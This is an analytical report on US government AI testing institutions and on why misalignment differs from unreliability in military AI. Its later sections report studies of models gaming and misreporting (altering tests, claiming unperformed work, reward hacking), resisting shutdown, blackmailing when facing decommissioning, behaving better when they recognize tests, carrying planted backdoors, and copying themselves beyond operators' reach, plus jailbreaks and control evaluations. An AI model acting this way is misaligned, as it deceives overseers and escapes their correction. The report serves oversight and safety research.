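There were good reasons to divide the work. AISI had a budget of about $10 million in 2024 and ran unclassified tests, so it was not equipped to judge a targeting aid, whereas the Army knows its own missions. Companies may also be more willing to give an unreleased model to a standards agency than to a customer negotiating a price.

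This division of work leaves some dangers that neither job covers. A model might behave well in AISI's tests and then take harmful actions on its own once the Army connects it to a military network. AISI would have tested the model but not the network, and the memorandum's list of nine risks for agencies did not include unintended behavior as a general category.

Models that serve both kinds of customer have since become common. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies, including SpaceX and OpenAI, to run their AI on its classified networks, according to *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

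### AISI's tasks and deadlines

The memorandum gave AISI five main tasks.

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release | 22 April 2025 |
| Issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks | 22 April 2025 |
| Develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning | 22 April 2025 |
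| Act as the government's primary point of contact with the developer when AISI or another agency finds that a model could be used to harm public safety significantly | None |
| Report to the president on test results, on whether fixes worked and on the quality of the test methods | 21 July 2025, then at least yearly |

Every fixed date fell after Biden left office, so his successor would decide whether to hold AISI to them.

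The tests of the two models had to cover four abilities. The first two were helping people carry out cyberattacks and helping them make biological or chemical weapons. The third was the ability to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and the fourth was the ability to automate the development and release of other models with such abilities. The fourth makes the others harder to contain, because shutting down one dangerous model helps less if it has already helped build others.

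These tests measure ability. A tester might tell a model to break into a practice network and see how far it gets without help. If the model fails, it probably could not do so on its own initiative either, but a success does not show whether it would ever try without an instruction. So the tests become less reassuring as models improve.

The developer guidance had a narrower focus. The White House required it to cover topics including measuring a model's usefulness for weapons and cyberattacks, dealing with people who use models to harass or impersonate others, and checking that safeguards work. The required topics did not include autonomous behavior, though AISI could add it.

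### Classified tests at the NSA and the Energy Department

Some tests require secret information. For example, a tester can't check whether a model has described a working bomb without knowing how to build one, and US law restricts that knowledge. Biden therefore assigned classified tests to agencies that already held the relevant secrets.

The NSA's AI Security Center had until 21 February 2025 to develop rapid classified tests of how far models could detect, create or worsen offensive cyber threats. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was to test for dangers to the whole country while another, CDAO, advised programs on whether their own systems worked.

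The Energy Department had the same deadline for nuclear and radiological risks. It was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The assignment included automated tests, a way for experts to attack a model by hand, and legal and technical arrangements for moving companies' models securely into government facilities. The department was to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model by 22 April 2025, and within 30 days of receiving the model.

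Testers had to examine models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more capable. Someone who steals a model, or downloads a published one, can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and a test of the original would then underestimate the danger.

For chemical and biological threats, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI had until 22 May 2025 to draw up a plan for classified tests. The plan had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for weapons development. This is difficult because a laboratory checking whether a model's recipe for a toxin works does much the same things as one making it for a weapon. The Energy Department also had to start a pilot project with suitable facilities by 21 July 2025.

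All the classified assignments concerned people misusing a model. The NSA, for example, was to assess how much AI systems could speed up cyberattacks "if misused". Only AISI's unclassified program was to test for autonomous malicious behavior, the danger closest to the AI safety field's main worry.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired, to coordinate this work. The first members came from the Defense Department (including CDAO and the NSA), the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories also joined. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos,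 Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, among them.

Members were to develop test methods and assess risks together, and to carry out red-teaming exercises. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities".

The announcement does not explain the last of these. It could mean testing whether a public model would help a foreign army design a better missile, or whether a model would be useful to American forces. The first is more likely, because the announcement lists preventing adversaries from misusing American technology as an aim, and the memorandum had just put the second outside AISI's job. Jessica Baweja, one of the Pacific Northwest laboratory's representatives, described the task as finding out what risks models might "present to the public" (quoted in PNNL, 2024).

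CDAO's membership was still useful because its staff could learn AISI's methods and tell AISI about the military's concerns. But the announcement gave the TRAINS taskforce no role in approving military systems, and the taskforce does not appear to have published any test results.

Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported at the time that AISI's future was in doubt because Trump intended to repeal Biden's executive order. The TRAINS taskforce survived, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to a note added to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

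### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI had started testing before the memorandum required it. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. AISI and its British counterpart then jointly tested one model from each company, publishing results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

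In the American cyber tests, a model had to break into deliberately insecure computers and find a hidden piece of text. Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a difference that could easily be luck. The o1 model solved 18 (45%), while the best comparison model again solved 14. That gap could also be partly luck, but o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them had. On the British institute's own apprentice-level challenges, however, o1 did worse than the best comparison model, so its lead depended on the choice of test.

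Another test measured how well a model could improve other AI models, on a scale where 100% matched the best human result. Claude averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best comparison model, while o1 scored about the same as the best model it was compared with. In biology, human experts outperformed Claude in most areas, but with specialized software Claude could match or exceed them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

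The most worrying result was that Claude's built-in safeguards failed against most of the publicly known jailbreaks the American testers tried. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The testers noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

The institutes warned that the findings were preliminary and did not show whether either model was safe to release. Neither report included a separate test of autonomous malicious behavior. The hacking tests resembled one in that the model worked through each challenge without help, but the testers had told it to hack.

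Anthropic had released the upgraded Claude two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so only o1 clearly counts toward the target of two. Anthropic later reported that both institutes had also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release in February 2025. Counting that test, AISI met the target about two months early.

### From AISI to CAISI

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not abolish AISI, but the institute's vocabulary soon changed. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of AISI's outside partners, and had asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI, a name that includes neither "Safety" nor "Security". Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February.

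CAISI's mandate kept the voluntary agreements, the unclassified tests and the role of main contact for industry. It added three tasks: comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for back doors in foreign models, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now contains the same mandate, with "AI" replaced by "SI", for "super intelligence".

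The institute's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's list had the same three items plus system autonomy. The new mandate omits system autonomy, as well as privacy, discrimination and civil rights. "Covert, malicious behavior" appears only as something to look for in adversaries' systems.

Testing is often how a risk is first demonstrated, which weakens one possible defense of the change, that a small office should study dangers it can demonstrate. A defender could also say that "such as" leaves room for other dangers. Back doors in foreign models are a reasonable concern, but American models can behave covertly too.

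Some people outside government did not see the change as a retreat. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought CAISI's mandate showed an understanding "that innovation and security must go hand in hand", and he wanted Congress to give the institute enough money and authority. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of a bill to write CAISI into law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year.

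Most of AISI's tasks survived in some form. The testing agreements continued after the government renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions. In 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The institute published a second draft of its guidance on misuse in January 2025 but does not appear to have finished it. It has since issued guidance on narrower subjects, such as the statistics of model tests. There is no public sign of the yearly report to the president, and the requirement ended when Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

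CAISI also supports the evaluation of AI during procurement under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, according to an item in NIST's news list. This did not violate the 2024 memorandum, which had barred only evaluations for national security use. The agreement shows that the institute could help buyers judge a product as well as warn the public about it.

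Much of its published work now concerns Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of GLM-5. This fits the priorities in a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026), which lists five areas of work for CAISI:

- Support the spread of AI through the US economy.
- Shape the international environment in favor of American AI.
- Track competition with China.
- Support the secure deployment of American AI.
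- Protect American AI from adversaries.

Only the fourth could easily include testing whether an American model is dangerous. The institute still continued that work, and ran another joint test with its British counterpart in 2026.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, three days before replacing Biden's memorandum, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It created a second system for examining frontier models before release, with the NSA at its center. The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part through the director of NIST, whom the agencies in charge only have to consult.

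The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to set up classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

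The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Companies can decline to share a model early, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking.

The new system is more secretive and narrower than AISI's was. It would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The system emphasizes cyber threats because Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April for being unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and because the NSA has the experts and secret information needed to test for that ability.

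Rebecca Hersman, former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, expects the next such alarm to be about biology. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she argues that CAISI and similar bodies can share information voluntarily and run unclassified tests, but lack the legal authority, secure computers and cleared staff to handle intelligence about weapons. She proposes a permanent center where government and companies would share such intelligence and test models against it. The classified biological and chemical tests planned in 2024 would have filled part of this gap. The government does not appear to have said publicly whether it carried them out.

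The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation wants research centers already under contract to the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments, and it wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. This seems a sensible compromise because the centers can handle secrets and do not depend on the AI companies for money, although they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

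Export controls soon raised doubts about how voluntary the arrangement was. On 12 June, Lutnick placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under controls that covered all foreign users, including those inside the United States, according to Fudan University. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, used a legal power that CAISI does not have. Anthropic disabled the models worldwide. It disputed the government's reasons, calling the trigger a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the players made up the rules as they went.

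The government completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### The institute in late 2026

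In the fall of 2026, the presidential order that renamed CDAO also gave CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, researchers already used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and some experts consider the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate.

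The institute still runs unclassified tests, writes guidance and chairs TRAINS, while the NSA decides which models count as covered. In October, the two also joined CISA in publishing advice on AI incidents. NSA (2026) announced the advice under the new name of its own center, the Super Intelligence Security Center. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents.

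The subject is close to system autonomy, which disappeared from the institute's mandate in 2025. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice, also refers to harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", three of the dangers covered by Biden's definition of AI safety. The institute's staff have evidently kept working on the problem, although the mandate does not mention it.

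On 24 November the institute asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model. If 30 of 100 volunteers complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 20 of another 100 complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. An experiment like this can reveal more about misuse than quizzing the model can, because a model may know the right answer but explain it badly. The experiment measures what people do with a model, so it would not detect a model that acted without them. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

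## Where misalignment differs from unreliability

Most military tests of AI measure whether a system does its job, and the civilian tests mostly measure what people could do with a model. Both are less suited to finding a system that does the wrong job well. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper published in March 2026, argues that national security agencies should treat misalignment as "a separate but related problem" to unreliability. It gives three differences:

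- Greater capability can make the result worse. Improving an unreliable system usually helps, but a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets may only get better at finding them.
- The fault can stay hidden during development, because the wrong objective happens to produce the right behavior under test conditions.
- Errors build on each other. A misaligned system may keep working toward the wrong objective, and it is more likely to counteract attempts at correction.

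### The coin-seeking agent

CNAS illustrates the hidden fault with an experiment in a simple video game. Researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it each time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. It had learned "go right" instead of "get the coin". This is called goal misgeneralization. The reward was correct, but the agent learned a different objective that earned the same reward during training.

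The agent had no concept of deception, but it shows two of the three differences. Making it faster and better at jumping would have raised its score in the original levels and made it reach the wrong place more reliably in the new ones. It would also have had a perfect record over any number of trials with the coin on the right, so it could have passed a zero-failure test at any level of reliability the testers chose.

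Moving the coin exposes the fault at once, just as adding snow to the trials would expose a classifier that fails in snow. But someone has to think of moving it, which is easy in a game with one coin and much harder for a planning aid, whose designers may not know which of many patterns in the training data it has learned. CNAS's military example is a system trained for tactical success that disregards the risk of escalation.

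Misalignment can also begin with a faulty reward. In another experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on camera. Researchers call this reward hacking. Moving the object might not have revealed the problem, because people would still have judged the arm through the same camera.

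Suppose a supply program plans 100 fuel deliveries and gets each one wrong by a single truckload. If each error is equally likely to be too much or too little, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically off by about 10 truckloads (the square root of 100). If the program has learned to keep rear depots full at the expense of units at the front, every error goes the same way, and the front is short by 100 truckloads. A miscalibrated fuel gauge could produce the same shortage, so one-sided errors do not prove misalignment. But a capable software agent might work against the person who tries to correct it, which a gauge cannot do.

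Misalignment and unreliability are harder to separate than CNAS's list suggests. CNAS counts the Patriot accidents of 2003 among the failures of reliability, but the British Tornado was shot down under a rule that the computer seems to have applied as written, so a faster computer would not have prevented it. The case differs from that of the coin-seeking agent because investigators could read the Patriot's classification rules and see that they were too broad, whereas engineers have no dependable way to read the objective of a large neural network.

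### How much clean trials can prove

A program office that cannot inspect a system's objective has to judge the system by its behavior. Suppose the office initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is faulty. A sound system never misbehaves, while a faulty one misbehaves in 5% of trials. The office runs 100 trials and sees no misbehavior.

A faulty system would get through 100 trials unnoticed with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.59%. Bayes' rule combines that figure with the initial suspicion:

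new suspicion = (0.10 × 0.0059) / (0.10 × 0.0059 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.07%

That is excellent evidence. But suppose the faulty system behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 80% of them. The fault can then show only in the remaining 20%, so it appears in 1% of trials instead of 5%. A faulty system now has a 37% chance of a clean record, and a clean record lowers the probability that the system is faulty only to about 3.9%. If the system recognizes every test, faulty and sound systems look identical, and that probability stays at 10% no matter how many trials the system passes.

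| Share of tests the faulty system recognizes | Chance that the fault shows in one trial | Suspicion after 100 clean trials | Clean trials needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.07% | 100 |
| 80% | 1% | 3.9% | 511 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 9.6% | About 10,300 |
| All | 0% | 10% | No number is enough |

Making the tests more realistic can therefore add far more evidence than running more of them. An office that cuts the share of tests the system recognizes from 99% to 80% gets about 20 times as much evidence from each trial. The calculation also assumes that each test has an independent chance of fooling the system. If the system recognizes everything from one simulator, further trials in that simulator add no evidence.

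In actual use there is no test for the system to recognize, so the fault again appears in 5% of cases, and every clean use counts fully as evidence against the fault. This is a good argument for the post-release monitoring that CDAO recommended, at least where a first mistake is tolerable and someone checks enough of the output to notice it.

### Evidence from frontier models

Recent models recognize many tests. According to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, indicated more than 80% of the time in some misalignment tests that it might be being tested. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did so less than 10% of the time in the same tests. When Anthropic suppressed parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

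The suppression result is more important because the model's awareness apparently accounted for some of its good behavior. A model can also remark that a situation looks artificial and then act as it would have anyway. The 80% still cannot be entered directly in the table above. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, in which case the problem is worse than the figure suggests. But the problem would be less serious if the model also suspects tests during real use and behaves well there too.

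Models also seem to become more aware that they may be under evaluation as they receive more reinforcement learning, which now drives much of the progress in frontier models. CNAS cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, as evidence that this increase can be sharp. If so, a clean evaluation record will often be weaker evidence of safety for a more capable model.

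The most dramatic examples of misbehavior come from staged situations. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments that placed leading models in simulated companies, where they could read and send email. In some scenarios the model faced decommissioning, and in others it had a goal that conflicted with the company's instructions. The models regularly took harmful actions, including blackmail. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers agreed that a real deployment would rarely contain so many cues toward misconduct. CNAS accepts the criticism and adds that misalignment has so far been more severe in experiments than in use. But it argues that a failure in a contrived setting still limits what developers can promise about other settings.

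Milder misbehavior occurs in ordinary work. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and found that its answers sometimes contradicted the reasoning it had written beforehand, for example by claiming it had done things it had not. Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered software tests so that its own code appeared to pass, even after being told not to. An officer reading a model's summary would want to know about either behavior, whatever its cause.

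Neither habit requires a hidden aim. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that scores well, including shortcuts the developers didn't mean to reward, so a model may simply learn to look successful. But altering a test takes some understanding of how the test works, so it isn't just a failure of ability, and a more capable model might hide the change better.

CNAS reports that xAI's Grok 4 showed a pronounced tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown. The model was released in July 2025 after a reportedly unprecedented amount of reinforcement learning, but evidence from one model is not enough to establish that the training caused this behavior.

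Developers can also reduce these problems. CNAS notes that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were especially prone to reward hacking, while later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. Greater capability can worsen misalignment, as described under the first difference, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

Removing an established fault may be harder. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and then to behave harmfully. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the fault. The experiment shows that a hidden fault can persist through such training, but not how often one arises by accident, because the researchers planted this one deliberately.

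### What the defense definitions covered

Defense officials used the term "alignment problem", but they gave it a different meaning. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) published a lexicon of AI terms, in which several entries describe the field as of December 2023. For generative AI, it defines alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". It defines the "alignment problem" as a mismatch between a model's responses and people's "moral or aesthetic preferences". CDAO filed both entries under ethics and governance rather than under its categories for security or for performance and evaluation, where a tester would be more likely to look.

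By this definition, the coin-seeking agent was aligned while the coin stayed on the right, because its behavior matched what people wanted. The definition is based on outputs, so it has the same weakness as the trials in the calculation. It also refers to human preferences in general, which may differ from the objective a commander has set. Another entry uses the term even more narrowly. It describes a prompting technique for "overcoming the alignment problem" by adding keywords that bring a model's output closer to the desired format and detail.

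CDAO knew of the more serious risk that a model could evade human control through deception. The lexicon reproduces the definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's 2023 executive order, including the clause on this risk, but the entries on alignment do not mention it.

The 2024 memorandum came closer to addressing misalignment by including "unintended behavior" in its definition of AI safety. But its passage on managing such risks opens with those "stemming from deliberate misuse and accidents". AISI's autonomy tests, the main practical step toward addressing the problem, measured only what a model could do when told to.

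Trump's 2026 memorandum introduced steerability, the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. The word "internal" improves on CDAO's lexicon because good outputs alone would not satisfy the definition. But steerability is people's ability to shape what a system pursues, whereas alignment is whether the system pursues what they intend. For example, a minesweeping robot with one fixed, correct objective is aligned but hardly steerable, while an air-defense system that accepts any new objective is highly steerable, including by an enemy who captures it.

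The objectives people give can also differ from the ones they intend. The trainers successfully steered the robotic arm toward the reward they had specified, but that reward was for appearing to grasp.

The table applies each definition to the coin-seeking agent.

| Term | Source | Result for the coin-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 2026 memorandum | Passes if the stated conditions put the coin on the right |
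| Robustness | 2026 memorandum | Fails as soon as testers move the coin |
| Alignment | CDAO lexicon | Seems aligned until testers move the coin |
| Unintended behavior | 2024 memorandum | Applies once somebody sees the agent pass the coin |
| Steerability | 2026 memorandum | Depends on whether trainers can replace "go right" with "get the coin" |
| Controllability | 2026 memorandum | Passes, because people can watch the agent and retrain it |

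Robustness addresses misalignment better than one might expect of an ordinary engineering term. For a simple agent that cannot recognize a test, varied trials are most of what testers need. The same trials would be much less useful for a model that could tell when it was being tested. Controllability has a similar limit, since monitoring depends on visible signs of trouble.

The 2026 memorandum's definition of AI incident response leaves another gap. It covers degraded performance and data loss, and the White House gives technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks as examples, but a model can competently pursue the wrong objective without any of these occurring. But the memorandum also ordered a roadmap for computing resources that should include an AI test range for national security, if Congress funds it. A realistic range could make tests harder for models to recognize, and the calculation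 suggests that this is the best use of money.

### Sections 1533 and 1535

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress gave the department two more opportunities to address misalignment, though it did not use that word.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), Congress ordered the defense secretary to create a team, led by the head of CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and documentation of how developers made each model. It must also cover compliance with ethical principles, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) understands as the department's own. Congress set no thresholds, and it wanted the team to enable "rapid development or procurement" as well as evaluate models.

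Several of these requirements could support work on alignment. The documentation could record what a developer rewarded during training, which CNAS thinks buyers need to know because it may not be apparent from the finished model. The framework must also let the department use other agencies' assessments, so CAISI's tests could count toward a military decision. The team may also add any element it considers appropriate. To use these options for alignment, its members would need to know enough about misalignment to look for it.

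The department must apply the framework to every "major" AI system. A system is major if it has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports the department's operations or other functions, and affects an important information system. Systems used solely for research, development or testing are exempt.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence. The act does not define that term, which usually means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of most of the services. The act reserves no seat for an alignment specialist, though the secretary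 can add members.

The committee's task most relevant to misalignment is to assess people's ability to "override" AI through technical, policy or other controls. It must also propose guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and prevent misuse. Its other duties concern forecasts of the technology, effects on military operations and adversaries' plans.

| Deadline | Requirement | Section |
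|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Establish the steering committee | 1535 |
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the assessment team | 1533 |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose lead organizations for different uses of AI | 1533 |
| 31 January 2027 | Report the committee's findings to Congress, with a public version | 1535 |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the assessment framework | 1533 |
| 31 December 2027 | Committee's authority ends | 1535 |
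| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | 1533 |
| 31 December 2030 | Team ends | 1533 |

A model that entered service in early 2026 could be obsolete before anyone had to assess it. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) make a similar point about the pace of new releases. They also note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its busy members might delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. But a committee this senior could get the department to prepare for problems it would otherwise put off.

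There is little public evidence of progress. On 3 March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee, which Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called "nascent". Banks wanted it to study China's leading figures in AI, the country's security practices, and what sabotage of frontier models might look like. His office's account, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026), also presents the committee as important for competition with China. These are legitimate subjects, and sabotage can resemble misalignment in its effects, but a committee that used its few meetings to discuss them would have little time left for the department's own models.

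Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met. The act does not require the department to announce the committee's creation or meetings, so the department may still have met the deadline. The secretary must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each of the assessment team's milestones, but those briefings need not be public. Neither the committee nor the team appears to have published any work by early December 2026.

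Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, testified to a House subcommittee on 14 May. The committee's deadline had passed six weeks earlier, and the team he was to lead was due in just over two weeks. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentions neither. It uses the word "alignment" once, for coordination with an Energy Department program. Stanley reported that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier models, had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, some of which advised on the law of armed conflict, and that Maven had more than 50,000 users. On AI-enabled warfare as a whole, he said the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to over three million people.

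One written statement can't cover everything, and Stanley offered to brief the subcommittee further on several projects. But both systems have far more users than the 500-user threshold, and an assessment framework matters because they are growing rapidly. It has also become harder to find out who would carry out an assessment. Vincent reported that department spokespersons declined in November to confirm who was running the Maven program.

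Some House members wanted to go further in the next year's act. In June 2026, Foushee (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that the department review "catastrophic and other significant risks" from its own use of advanced AI, including risks related to different levels of autonomy. Another proposed amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have had CDAO prepare the department for the national security implications of artificial general intelligence.

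### Whether misalignment needs its own experts and tests

CNAS wants the government to recognize alignment as a distinct area of expertise and to add it to the subjects CAISI covers. It cites Matteo Pistillo's *Keep AI Testing Defense-Worthy*, which Lawfare published in January 2026, for the view that misalignment raises difficulties beyond those of general unreliability. Pistillo also commented on CNAS's paper, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

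The best reason for separate expertise is that ordinary engineering habits can backfire. Engineers normally fix a fault found in testing and retest until the system passes, as CDAO's 2025 assurance framework also prescribes. With a frontier model, the fault may appear in the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If developers train the model not to write such reasoning, they may teach it to hide the problem. A purchasing rule that rejected any model with suspicious reasoning would encourage developers to train models this way.

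Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit loopholes in training, known as reward hacking, sometimes went on to misbehave in unrelated tasks. When the developers explicitly described the loopholes as acceptable during training, the wider misbehavior did not develop, and they could deal with the loopholes separately. A test officer unfamiliar with this research would probably recommend telling the model that the loopholes were unacceptable.

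CNAS also recommends what researchers call control evaluations. In these, an agency assumes that a model is working against it, gives a red team the same access the model would have, and checks whether the safeguards catch the team. A bank might test its defenses against a dishonest employee in the same way, without suspecting anyone in particular. The method has the advantage of not depending on whether the model can recognize a test, because people play the model's part.

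A second model can help monitor the first, but only if the two fail differently. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If they come from the same developer and miss exactly the same actions, the figure stays at 10%. CNAS therefore advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers.

Skeptics can accept some of these measures and still doubt the theory behind them. Khlaaf and Myers West, for example, think that speculation about dangerous machine intentions has distracted officials from ordinary safety engineering. The most alarming experiments were contrived, and no public evidence shows a fielded military system pursuing aims of its own. CNAS hypothesizes that misalignment may be more likely in war, partly because conditions are unfamiliar and partly because fiction about military AI turning on its operators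 may have influenced the models. But it concedes that researchers have hardly studied whether a military setting changes a model's behavior.

A second skeptical argument is that good engineering already deals with the problem. Varied trials would have caught the coin-seeking agent. A hardware timer cuts power to a warhead regardless of the software's objective. The limits organizations place on a system's access and authority restrict a misaligned model as well as a faulty one. Many military systems are also too simple for the worst cases to arise. A vehicle classifier may learn the wrong pattern, but it cannot detect that it is being tested or act on that information.

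The skeptics are right that a separate alignment test would add little to thorough trials of such systems in varied conditions. For frontier models, their argument depends on engineering that the department did not yet have. Its binding test procedures excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning, the techniques behind these models. More fundamentally, ordinary testing relies on a system behaving in trials as it does in use. The measured results for Sonnet 4.5 give a specific reason to doubt that it will, regardless of one's view about machine intentions.

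Of the three differences CNAS describes, the evidence is strongest for faults that stay hidden in tests. The evidence is mixed on whether the problem grows with capability, since later models have sometimes been both more capable and better behaved. There is the least evidence that errors build on each other or that models resist correction outside the laboratory, although researchers have seen models try to resist shutdown in experiments.

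It would make little sense to give every program an alignment review, because specialists are scarce. Oliverio reported that most posts in the department's responsible AI office were empty in early 2026, and specialists who are studying deception aren't checking the age of target data. According to the leaked accounts, ordinary faults of that kind were to blame for the Minab strike.

CNAS identifies two uses of AI where misalignment might be irreversible. In cyber operations, a model with enough skill and access could copy itself to computers beyond its operators' reach. In AI research, a model that writes training data for its successors or evaluates them could pass on its faults. In 2025, CNAS judged that self-copying was not yet a pressing concern because models lacked the skill, but their hacking abilities have improved greatly since then.

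These two uses are sensible places to start because the possible harm is large and the number of systems is small, but Section 1533 is poorly designed for them. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users, and the act exempts systems with fewer than 500 users and systems used solely for research and development. The department could finish every assessment the act requires by January 2028 without examining a cyber agent run by a team of 40 or a model that helps train other models.
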